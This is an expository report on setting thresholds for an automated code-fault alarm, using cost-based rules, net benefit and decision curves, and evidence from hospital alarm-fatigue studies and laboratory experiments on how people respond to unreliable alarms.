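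A false-alarm budget chosen without regard to how much each type of error matters can also be wasteful. In an example from *A layman's note on a class of frequentist hypothesis testing problems* (2015), which is equivalent to a d′ of 2, fixing the false-alarm rate at 5% leaves a miss rate of 36%. If the two rates matter equally, setting both to 16% is better because it reduces their sum from 41% to 32%.

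The same approach can limit misses instead. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, use the example of cancer diagnosis, where the error to limit is telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy. Limiting misses can require flagging a large share of cases. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a model that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients had to flag 37% of patients in one database and 75% in another to catch 90% of deaths, which the researchers considered impractical.

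A team with a fixed review capacity checks the highest-scoring changes until its reviewers run out of time. It needs only the scores and the number of reviews it can complete, not labelled faults. The benefit from the same workload can vary, however. In the intensive-care study, flagging the top 10% of patients caught 52% of deaths in the first database, with a precision of 55%, and 34% in the second, with a precision of 32%.

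Code changes usually arrive one at a time, so a team would have to set the threshold from past scores and accept more alarms on some days than others. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* takes this approach for hospital patients who may need palliative care. It considers thresholds that would flag 5% to 20% of cases. Flagging 10% would have produced about six alerts a day on average.

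When faults become rarer, the capacity rule lowers the threshold to keep reviewers busy, whereas the cost rule raises it. If faults became rare enough, the capacity rule would have reviewers spend their time on changes whose probability of a fault is below the break-even point. The team should therefore treat its capacity as an upper limit and stop earlier if further reviews are no longer worthwhile.

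In the example with a 5% base rate, the review limit is too tight. The fiftieth change on the list has about a 24% chance of being faulty, so reviewing it takes 10 minutes and saves an average of about 73 minutes of later work. One more hour of reviewing would save about seven hours. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) study a similar problem with intensive-care beds. Letting very high-risk patients use converted surgical beds recovered some of the benefit lost to the shortage, but made each false alarm more costly. A development team could similarly call in a second reviewer only for changes with very high scores.

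A minimum precision is the easiest rule to explain to developers, since it means that, say, half of all alarms will be right. To set it, the team needs either the base rate and the ROC curve or a large enough sample of checked alarms. The rule reacts most strongly when faults become rarer. At a base rate of 1%, the alarm goes off twice in 1,000 changes and catches one of the ten faults. The rule also excludes worthwhile reviews, because precision is an average over all alarms. At a base rate of 5%, the alarm stays silent on changes with a 25% chance of being faulty, even though reviewing one would save 75 minutes on average and take 10.

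Keeping an old threshold after conditions change can do just as much harm. Swets and colleagues describe HIV tests whose manufacturers chose thresholds for screening donated blood. Doctors later used the tests with the same thresholds to diagnose people, in groups where infection rates ranged from 0.03% to 45%. If the costs were the same in every group, the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold would have ranged from about 3,000 in the group with the lowest infection rate to nearly 1 in the group with the highest.

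### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers often compare prediction models by their net benefit, which counts false alarms as a deduction from hits:

net benefit = πH − (1 − π)F × q*/(1 − q*)

Here q* is the break-even probability. In the worked example, q*/(1 − q*) is 1/29, so 29 false alarms cancel out one hit. The 44 hits and 238 false alarms give a net benefit of 0.035 per change, equivalent to catching 35 faults per 1,000 changes with no false alarms. In the same units, the net benefit is 17 for flagging every change and zero for flagging none. If the base rate falls to 1%, the alarm's net benefit is still about 4, but that of flagging every change is −24.

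A decision curve plots net benefit against break-even probability, alongside the net benefit of flagging everything and of flagging nothing. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) use prostate biopsies as an example in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has a break-even probability of 10% and so regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Their curve stops at 20% because they consider it unreasonable to require a higher risk before doing a biopsy.

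The method tests whether an alarm is worth having, and Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to choose the threshold. If a team picked the range where its probe looked best, its judgment of how bad a missed fault is would depend on the probe's performance. The team should first agree on a reasonable range, perhaps by asking developers how many changes they would reread to find one fault, and then check whether the alarm beats both simple policies throughout that range.

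Net benefit can also reveal miscalibrated risk predictions, which the AUC cannot. Dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the AUC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk would then appear to have a 4% risk and might decline a biopsy. Vickers and colleagues mention a real prostate model that, because it underestimated risk, was worse than biopsying every man with an elevated screening result.

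### When nobody knows what a missed fault costs

Teams may not know V, because most faults cost little but a few cause an outage or a data leak. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) write in *Imbalanced classification* that assigning such costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral", and that experts often can't supply them.

Swets and colleagues reply that any threshold implies some balance of costs and benefits, so it is better to state that balance and let people criticize it. Running the rule backwards gives the time a caught fault must save for a given threshold to be optimal. With the example probe, a 5% base rate and 10-minute reviews, that time is about an hour for a false-alarm budget of 5% and about 25 minutes for a budget of 1%. For a threshold of 0.5 on an accurate probability, it is 20 minutes, whatever the base rate. A team that thinks catching one of its faults saves more time than its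 threshold implies has a reason to lower the threshold.

The implied value of catching a fault can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If the base rate falls to 1%, a team that keeps its 5% budget is acting as though a caught fault now saves four and a half hours. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in a philosophical paper on how values should influence standards of evidence, make the general point that under signal detection theory, no one can set a threshold from values without also considering base rates.

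Feng and colleagues describe a shortcut that sets the cost ratio equal to the ratio of common to rare cases. A miss would then count as 19 times as bad as a false alarm at a base rate of 5%, and 99 times as bad at 1%. This avoids a difficult conversation about how bad each error is, but there is no reason a bug should do five times as much damage because bugs have become rarer.

Making the costs explicit doesn't guarantee agreement. In a survey cited by Swets and colleagues, a quarter of the medical directors of AIDS counselling and testing centres would discuss reduced life expectancy with a patient whose probability of infection was above 15%, while half would wait until it was at least 95%. But without an agreed threshold, people apply their own. When the US Air Force had 121 technicians use ultrasound to look for cracks in the same 149 metal specimens, their false-alarm rates ranged from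 zero to almost 100%.

A rough estimate of V is often enough. Flores and colleagues note that experts who can't state an exact cost ratio can often give plausible bounds. If a caught fault saves 300 minutes but the team sets its threshold as if it saved 150 or 600, the team loses less than 5% of the net saving. The number of alarms changes much more, from 173 with the lower estimate to 417 with the higher one. If a team is unsure within a range like this, it seems sensible to start near the stricter end.

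Faults that differ widely in severity are a more serious problem, because the rule uses the average saving per fault caught, and a few disasters can dominate that average. Suppose catching a fault saves one hour in 99 cases out of 100 and 400 hours in the other. The average saving is about 300 minutes, which gives the threshold with 282 alarms. A team that used the typical saving of 60 minutes would choose the threshold with 76. At a base rate of 5%, a 400-hour fault appears only about once in 2,000 changes, so several months of records might not contain one. The average should also include only the faults that the alarm catches. If the probe tends to miss the disastrous ones, the rest may not justify the lower threshold.

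### Payment code and prototypes

If a team can tell in advance which code would be costly to get wrong, it can use several thresholds. The next table uses the same probe and a base rate of 5% throughout. The costs are invented.

| | Payment code | Ordinary code | Prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per review | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time saved per caught fault | 40 hours | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
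| Break-even probability | 0.8% | 3.3% | 33% |
| False-alarm rate | 54% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Hit rate | 97% | 87% | 37% |
| Alarms per 1,000 changes | 565 | 282 | 33 |
| Precision | 9% | 15.5% | 55% |

For payment code, the alarm flags more than half of all changes. It saves a net 1,757 hours per 1,000 changes, only about 5% more than the 1,667 hours saved by reviewing everything. Reviewing everything would be a reasonable choice, since it doesn't depend on the probe working as well on payment code as on its test data. For the prototype, the alarm saves less than four hours per 1,000 changes, so it is hardly worth installing.

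The base rate may also differ between the two. If earlier tests had reduced faults in payment code to 1% of changes, the best threshold at the same costs would raise 217 alarms per 1,000 changes instead of 565.

OpenAI's reviewer similarly lets teams adjust the balance between precision and recall through written instructions for each repository or package. Trębacz and colleagues note that a typo in a comment may not be worth mentioning in a personal research notebook.

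If the same reviewers handle all the code, ranking changes by expected saving per minute of review, q × V/C, uses their time better than ranking by score alone. A payment change with a 5% chance of being faulty saves an expected 6 minutes per minute of review, while a prototype change with a 60% chance saves 1.8. The payment change should be reviewed first, even though it is far more likely to be a false alarm.

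## What hospital studies show about alarm fatigue

The cost rule for setting a threshold assumes that reviewers examine every flagged change carefully, however many false alarms they have already seen that day. In intensive care units, where monitors sound around the clock and most alarms need no action, staff may come to respond slowly, half-heartedly or not at all. Clinicians call this alarm fatigue, and hospital researchers have studied it for years. All the evidence comes from hospital staff and patient monitors, so it can't show directly how programmers would respond to a probe.

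*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death in 2010 that brought the problem to public attention in the United States. The patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

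### How a bedside monitor raises an alarm

Bedside monitors track vital signs, including oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood that is carrying oxygen. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues, 2023) describes the monitor settings in a Helsinki hospital. The monitor averaged oxygen saturation over the last 12 seconds and raised an alarm when the average had been below 90% for 5 seconds. Staff can therefore change the number of alarms by adjusting the limit, the averaging period or the delay. If a patient's average dips to 88% for 8 seconds, these settings produce an alarm, but a limit of 87% or a delay of 10 seconds would not.

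The limit works like a probe's threshold, except that low readings can trigger the alarm as well as high ones. Jämsä and colleagues note that manufacturers deliberately choose settings with low specificity, and so a high false-alarm rate. A missed cardiac arrest can kill a patient, while a false alarm takes up a little of a nurse's time, so the break-even probability is very low. But this calculation treats each alarm separately and leaves out any effect that false alarms have on the response to later real ones.

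Monitors also raise technical alarms, for example when a sensor falls off. These made up 71.5% of the alarms in the Helsinki operating rooms. They don't indicate that the patient is ill, but someone may still have to reattach the sensor.

### A month of alarms in five intensive care units

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the 77 beds of five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The 461 patients generated 2,558,760 alarms: 1,154,201 for heart rhythm, 612,927 for other measurements outside their limits, and 791,632 technical ones. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

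Four nurse scientists examined all 12,671 alarms of six audible heart-rhythm types and classified 11,251 of them, or 88.8%, as false. They had recordings from seven leads, which show the heart's electrical activity from different angles, and often blood pressure or oxygen readings as well. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
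| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers instead of pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a moderate rhythm from the lower chambers) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |

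The last column is the share of alarms that were false, although Drew and colleagues call it the false positive rate. Overall precision was therefore about 11%. The study can't provide a false-alarm rate or a hit rate, because the nurse scientists examined only alarms, not the periods between them.

A single patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, so the overall percentage of false alarms is less typical than it looks. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

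That patient's heartbeats produced only small signals in six of the seven leads, so the monitor often failed to count them and reported pauses or a stopped heart (asystole), even though the seventh lead showed the beats clearly. The problem was common, with beats visible in at least one lead in 91% of false asystole alarms and 94% of false pause alarms. Other false alarms came from patients with pacemakers or a conduction problem called bundle branch block, whose normal beats look like a dangerous rhythm. The monitors had a mode for pacemakers, but nurses had turned it on for only a third of the patients who needed it. Movements such as brushing one's teeth also caused false alarms, because they can produce a signal that resembles a life-threatening rhythm. Poor signal quality affected only 9% of the false alarms.

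The limits caused many more alarms. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat averaging 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the hospital's upper limit was 130. Staff already knew about the irregular rhythm, but nobody silenced the alarm for it or changed the limit. The monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

### Correct alarms that need no action

That patient's heart-rate alarms were correct, since the rate was above 130, but they were useless because staff already knew. Some studies count such alarms as false and others count them as true, which is one reason published figures are hard to compare.

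The difference was large for ventricular tachycardia. Drew and colleagues confirmed 502 alarms for it as true, but 334 of them came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168 episodes, only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. The remaining 156 (93%) were too brief to need treatment.

An alarm can also become useless when medical knowledge changes. In the 1960s, doctors believed that extra heartbeats from the lower chambers often led to fatal rhythms, so manufacturers built monitors to detect them and nurses gave drugs to suppress them. A trial published in 1989 found that patients who received the drugs were more likely to die than those who received a placebo. Doctors stopped treating the extra beats, but the alarms remained. In San Francisco, they accounted for 854,901 alarms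 in a month, a third of the total, though the hospital had made them silent.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) distinguish valid alarms from actionable ones in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. They call an alarm valid if it correctly describes the patient's condition. They call a valid alarm actionable if it led, or should have led, staff to intervene or consult a colleague at the bedside. They used video from a children's hospital to classify 2,445 alarms about patients' conditions.

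| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the patient's condition | 24% | 61% |
| Correct, but no action needed | 63% | 38% |
| Action needed | 13% | 1% |

Better sensors would help less than these figures might suggest, because 83% of the alarms that were correct about the patient's condition in intensive care, and 97% of those on the ward, needed no action. Of the heart-rate alarms in intensive care, 95% were correct and 1% needed action.

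The share of actionable alarms varies between hospitals. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016), which covers 32 studies, found shares from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care and from 20% to 36% on adult wards. Only four of the 24 observational studies met the review's criteria for a lower risk of bias, which included two independent reviewers and a clear definition of "actionable".

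Some researchers judge whether an alarm mattered by how long it lasted. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,212 hours of monitoring from 49 premature newborns in a Kenyan hospital. There were 565,413 alarms, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. The researchers infer that many of these short alarms didn't reflect a lasting deterioration and needed no action. That is plausible, but nobody checked the alarms one by one. The paper's separate counts for oxygen and pulse rate add up to only about 116,000, so the total also depends heavily on which alerts are included and what counts as a single alarm.

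An alarm can also be short because someone acted. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* found that 94% of oxygen alarms were in the lower of two priority classes, and that two thirds of those stopped without anyone silencing them. However, the monitor's records couldn't show whether a nurse had repositioned the baby or given it more oxygen.

A stronger reason to think many of the Kenyan alarms were unnecessary is that half of all oxygen readings lay outside the limits of 85% and 96%, mostly above the upper one. An upper limit makes sense for babies receiving extra oxygen, because too much can harm them. The protocol recommended turning off the upper limit for other babies, but staff didn't do so consistently.

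### Do nurses respond more slowly after many alarms?

Counting useless alarms shows that staff have a reason to become less responsive, but not whether they do. To test this, Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. For 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a door or window. They compared this with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours. The modelled times in the table are estimates from a model fitted to all the response times, and all times are in minutes.

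| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: median | Intensive care: modelled | Ward: median | Ward: modelled | Ward: time by which nurses had answered 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 25 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 45 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 | 64 |

The modelled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward, but the top group in intensive care contains only 27 alarms, and its modelled time has a 95% confidence interval of 4.3 to 12.7 minutes. On the ward, the median response was fastest after 80 or more alarms. The modelled time still rose because the slowest responses became much slower, with one alarm in ten going unanswered for more than an hour.

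Alarm fatigue is one possible explanation. Another is that the nurses with the most alarms were also the busiest, and the sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for workload. A third is that the nurses were learning. If 80 alarms from a child have needed no action, the next one probably won't either, so a nurse who finishes another task first may be responding sensibly to that child's record. The study can't distinguish this kind of learning from inattention.

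The same research group later ran a larger study at the hospital, filming 100 patients and 38 nurses for 551 hours. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of recent nonactionable alarms had no effect on response time. This considerably weakens the earlier result, because the second study had more than twice as much video and used a model that considered many factors together, which better separated the effect of alarms from other influences.

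The second study did find that nurses responded faster if they had less than a year's experience, were caring for only one patient, or had previously responded to an alarm from the same patient, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* They responded more slowly when family members were with the child, perhaps because they expected the family to call for help. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. If that increase compounds, response times would be about 75% longer after four hours.

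The researchers suggested that years of exposure to useless alarms might matter more than exposure in the previous two hours. New nurses' faster responses fit this idea, but experienced nurses might also respond more slowly because they are better at recognizing which alarms can wait. Tiredness from the work could explain the slowdown over a shift.

Nurses took about seven minutes on average to respond to alarms, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable. They seem to have been good at predicting which alarms were important. A long average response time may therefore reflect careful selection, and a hospital that tried to speed up responses to every alarm could take nurses away from patients who needed them.

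Studies from other hospitals also find small or selective effects. Of the papers Paine and colleagues reviewed, nine measured responses to alarms, but only two examined how response time changed with the number of alarms. One was Bonafide and colleagues' first study. In the other, on an adult ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest. That study found no association between response time and exposure to *false* alarms.

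*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) draws on far more data, with 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. The researchers measured how long staff took to confirm each alarm on the monitor. The median was 11 seconds for severe alarms and 132 seconds for less severe ones. The median for severe alarms rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour, while the median for less severe alarms rose by one second for every 4.8.

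At these slopes, the rise in technical alarms from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to 350 in the afternoon would add about 2 seconds to the response to a severe alarm and 52 seconds to the response to a less severe one. Staff apparently prioritized the severe alarms at the expense of the others. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alarms, because busy hours also bring more patients and more work. Johansson and colleagues also couldn't tell which alarms were false.

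### How nurses choose which alarms to answer

*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) compared nurses' opinions with their behaviour in a Dutch neonatal unit. Most of the 56 nurses who completed a questionnaire considered critical alarms clinically relevant. The researchers filmed the rooms of ten infants for 2,369 hours, during which the equipment raised 5,967 critical alarms. When an alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds only 26% of the time.

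Many alarms would have stopped before a nurse could reach the room, which may partly explain the 26% response rate. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted 10 seconds or less, and when a nurse did come, the median arrival time was 55 seconds. The nurses were also selective. The odds of a response were 1.47 times as high for a slow heartbeat as for low oxygen, and rose by 15% for every additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Nurses responded faster to unstable infants and more slowly to those with chronic illness.

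Nurses make this selection using information beyond the alarm itself. The Dutch nurses carried devices that notified them of critical alarms, and they considered the infant's history before deciding whether to go. More than half also wanted the device to show the recorded signal. In the first Philadelphia study, the messages on nurses' phones contained only a room number and the word "monitor", so nurses had to find out what was wrong from another source.

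Alerts in electronic prescribing and sepsis prediction resemble code review more than monitor alarms do, because they appear as text while someone is doing another task. Doctors can override such an alert by giving a reason, whereas nurses never have to give one for not walking to a room. The monitor studies can't show how often doctors override these alerts or how often they are right to do so, and nurses' response rates aren't a substitute.

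### Wider limits, longer delays and individual settings

The simplest way to reduce alarms is to widen the limits. Paine and colleagues describe a randomized trial in a recovery room that compared oxygen alarm limits of 90% and 85%. The lower limit produced 61% fewer alarms, but patients had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen. Presumably, an alarm at 90% prompted staff to act before the level fell further.

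Lowering the limit, like raising a probe's threshold, removes useful warnings along with useless ones. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra episodes did and whether fewer alarms made staff more responsive.

Unlike a change to the alarm limit, a delay takes into account whether the abnormal reading lasts. Jämsä and colleagues estimated that an extra 10-second delay would eliminate up to 42% of low-oxygen alarms in their operating rooms. Lowering the limit from 90% to 88% would eliminate up to 30%, and doing both up to 55%. These figures were calculated from old recordings and are maximums, because some readings might have kept falling past the new limit. Masabo and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a 15-second delay would cut alarms by 70%, but Drew and colleagues point out that this estimate also came from recordings, without measuring what happened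 to patients.

Delaying an alarm can be dangerous when a patient deteriorates suddenly. The recovery-room researchers used their trial data to simulate a 15-second delay. It would have reduced alarms about as much as the lower limit did, but it would also have postponed the detection of sudden, severe falls in oxygen. In the San Francisco data, excluding the patient with the implanted device, a 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms. A 30-second delay would have removed 93%, but Drew and colleagues considered it too extreme because every episode that lasted that long was a cardiac arrest.

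Hospitals have usually introduced several changes at once, which makes it hard to tell which one worked. Paine and colleagues reviewed one project that combined wider alarm limits with alarm delays on a children's ward. The ward had fewer alarms and missed no sudden deteriorations. Another project in the review made both changes and also monitored every patient in a high-risk group. That ward had only four alarms per patient per day, fewer emergencies and fewer transfers to intensive care, but the benefit may have come from monitoring patients who previously would not have been monitored. Paine and colleagues call such interventions promising but unproven.

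Hospitals can also reach opposite decisions about the same alarm. Drew and colleagues' hospital found that 95% of accelerated ventricular rhythm alarms were false and that none accompanied an emergency call. It then turned them into silent messages, expecting to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. Another hospital, also trying to reduce alarms, gave this rhythm the most urgent alarm available so that nurses would look at it as it happened. The first decision seems better supported, because guidelines recommend no treatment for this rhythm.

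Tailoring alarm limits to each patient should lose fewer useful warnings than widening them for everyone. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021) trained 60 nurses in an Iranian intensive care unit to adjust limits, replace electrodes daily and set alarm delays. Two observers recorded alarms for 100 hours before the training and 100 hours after it.

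| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 552 | 255 |
| True alarms, including technical ones | 142 | 267 |
| All alarms | 694 | 522 |
| Share of alarms that were true | 20% | 51% |
| Effective responses | 270 | 245 |
| Share of alarms with an effective response | 38.9% | 46.9% |

Yousefinya and colleagues found that the share of alarms with an effective response rose, but this was because there were fewer alarms. The number of effective responses fell slightly. They conclude that training can increase the frequency of appropriate responses, but if nurses had become more responsive to real problems, one would expect more effective responses, especially as true alarms nearly doubled.

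Adjusting limits and replacing electrodes can remove false alarms, but it's hard to see how they would increase true alarms so much. The patients may have been sicker in the second period, or the observers may have classified alarms differently. The study had no comparison unit without training, and its results don't include any measure of harm to patients. Personal settings were still rare after the training, when 86% of alarms came from monitors with standard settings.

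### What counts as alarm fatigue

*Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition; many had no formal definition. It proposes one that combines repeated exposure to frequent or nonactionable alarms, sensory overload, emotional strain, and reduced responsiveness. This covers most of what researchers mean by the term, but it combines a cause, a feeling and a behaviour that need not occur together. For example, a nurse can find alarms exhausting and still answer the important ones immediately, as the Philadelphia results suggest, or can feel fine and ignore them.

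Studies differ as much in how they measure alarm fatigue as in how they define it. Michels and colleagues counted 27 methods, of which 16 were questionnaires, six were observations or direct measurements, four were laboratory tasks and one was an interview. The most common questionnaire appeared in nine studies. Some studies found more alarm fatigue among experienced staff, while others found less.

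Self-reports give the most dramatic figures. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, cite a source in which 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. This is good evidence that nurses recognize the problem, but it doesn't show how many alarms they ignore or whether any of those alarms mattered. A nurse who silences one useless alarm a month could give the same answer as one who silences every alarm. Of the 20 staff Johansson and colleagues interviewed, some thought that frequent alarms delayed the response to clinical alarms, while others believed that colleagues still reacted quickly to the most severe ones, which fits the confirmation times better.

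Direct measurements don't always measure fatigue, either. Some of the studies in Michels and colleagues' review recorded the number of alarms, the ratio of true to false ones, or the noise level in decibels. These describe what staff are exposed to, so using them to measure fatigue assumes the link between exposure and fatigue that researchers are trying to establish. Jämsä and colleagues acknowledge that the size of this link is unknown, yet they assess fatigue indirectly from the number of alarms and from signs that staff found the alarms unreliable. One sign was that staff silenced or acknowledged only 19% of alarms. But 28% of the alarms lasted less than 10 seconds, and many of those probably stopped before anyone could press a button.

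A better test would compare how quickly nurses respond to *actionable* alarms after many useless alarms and after few. Actionable alarms are so rare that this would take many hours of observation. On the ward in Bonafide and colleagues' first study, about 105 hours of video contained only 14. Collecting 100 would take roughly 750 hours, and a nurse would already be in the room for many of them. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports in-person observations instead, and the patient needed an intervention in just 14 of the observed responses, or 7%. Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because researchers can decide how many alarms are real.

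## How people respond to alarms that are often wrong

In laboratory experiments that vary precision (the share of alarms that are real), people generally act on fewer alarms as precision falls. The size of the drop depends on whether they can check an alarm before acting and on how busy they are. Most participants in these experiments have been students running a simulated factory, chemical plant or cockpit, and none were programmers reviewing code.

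### The reviewer as a second detector

In 1985, Sorkin and Woods analysed an alarm and the person watching it as two detectors working together, each with its own d′ and threshold, or criterion. Here, the probe flags a code change, and the reviewer reads the change and decides whether it is faulty.

A reviewer who knows the alarm's record knows, before reading anything, that a flagged change is faulty with probability P, the alarm's precision. Reading the code adds evidence with a likelihood ratio of its own. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the probe's, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the reviewer should call the change faulty when

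likelihood ratio > (1 − P)/P

With a probe d′ of 1.81 and a base rate of 5%, a false-alarm rate of 3.5% gives a precision of 43%. Evidence from reading the code then needs a likelihood ratio above 1.3 to make an error more likely than not. At the cost-optimal false-alarm rate of 25%, precision is 15.5% and the ratio has to exceed 5.5. A sensible reviewer therefore demands much stronger evidence before accepting the less precise alarm. The table shows how this affects a reviewer whose own d′ is 1.79, and compares it with the effect of tiredness that lowers d′ to 1.0.

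| Reviewer | Flagged faults recognized | Flagged sound changes wrongly called faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, precision 43% | 77% | 15% |
| Alert, precision 15.5%, stricter criterion | 48% | 3% |
| Tired, precision 43%, same criterion as in the first row | 48% | 15% |

The alert reviewer with the imprecise alarm and the tired reviewer miss the same share of faults, so a team that counts only missed faults can't tell them apart. Rest wouldn't help the alert reviewer, who needs a more precise alarm or a clear statement that missing a fault is worse than rejecting sound code. The tired reviewer needs breaks or fewer changes to read. If urged to be more suspicious, the tired reviewer would catch more faults but also reject more sound code.

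Some hospital evidence suggests that clinicians miss alarms because they apply a stricter criterion for responding, rather than because they are exhausted. Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce (2015), in *Alarm system management*, found that the factor most often associated with clinicians' responses was how informative the alarms were, which is close to precision. They found no support in the literature for a direct effect of the total number of alarms. In a survey by Joshi and colleagues, Dutch nurses didn't feel that they received more alarms than they could handle, although they answered only about a quarter of critical alarms within 90 seconds. Neither result rules out fatigue, which could build up alongside a sensible reluctance to respond.

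### Response rates that follow precision

People respond less to alarms after many false ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published a book on false alarms, *Cry Wolf*, in 1984. To measure the effect, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted 138 students during a demanding manual task with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true (*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 1995). About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

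Matching the response rate to precision in this way is called probability matching. It is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are true. If 30% of alarms are true, ignoring them all is right 70% of the time, while responding to a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). People seem to match on impulse rather than after thinking it through. Koehler and James (2009) found in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* that many people who matched when money was at stake agreed that always choosing the likelier option was better once someone described it to them.

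People also respond more slowly to alarms with low precision. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that responses were mostly quick when at least 39% of warnings were true, but slow when 25% were.

The most detailed results come from Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product, about six a minute. The alarm always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The researchers varied its precision from 10% to 90% by making between about 5% and 82% of the containers faulty. The students practised with feedback and then saw the alarm's true record. They gained points for correct decisions and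 lost as many for wrong ones, and they could not check the containers themselves.

By the second half of the experiment, students responded to about 16% of alarms when precision was 10%, and to nearly all of them when it was 70% or 90%. At 50% and below, the averages looked like probability matching, but individual students varied widely. Of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten and three responded to almost everything. The other 16 responded to some alarms, usually at a rate somewhat above the precision. If a team responds to 50% of alarms on average, it is therefore possible that every reviewer responds to half of them, or that half the reviewers ignore them all.

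Ignoring the alarms was rational for students whose alarms were usually false. The penalties were equal and the students had no other information to judge an alarm by, so they earned the most points by ignoring every one. This also left them more time for the arithmetic.

### When people can check an alarm

A developer who receives an alarm can check it by reading the code. Manzey and colleagues tested the effect of checking in their second experiment, in which 80 students could open an image that showed whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which the students couldn't do the arithmetic.

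The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked nearly all of them, and nobody ignored more than 90%. Students made the right decision on 98% of alarms when precision was 10%, compared with 87% when it was 90%, because they trusted the more precise alarm and often acted without checking. Because of the extra care, students in the groups with a precision of 50% or less completed about 19% fewer supply orders than their counterparts in the first experiment.

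Making the check slower changed little. When it took about 14 seconds, only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding another task had a larger effect. At 10% precision, students with the extra task ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. At 30% precision, checking was still the most common response.

These results make it doubtful that reviewers will always match their response rate to the alarm's precision. But the checks in the experiment were quick and conclusive, while a reviewer may read a function for ten minutes and still not know whether it contains an error. The experiment also covered hundreds of decisions rather than months of work.

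### Compliance, reliance and a good alarm that people underused

An alarm influences people both when it sounds and when it is silent. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested distinguishing compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is refraining from action when it doesn't. In the paper's experiment, people partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to invalid ones throughout.

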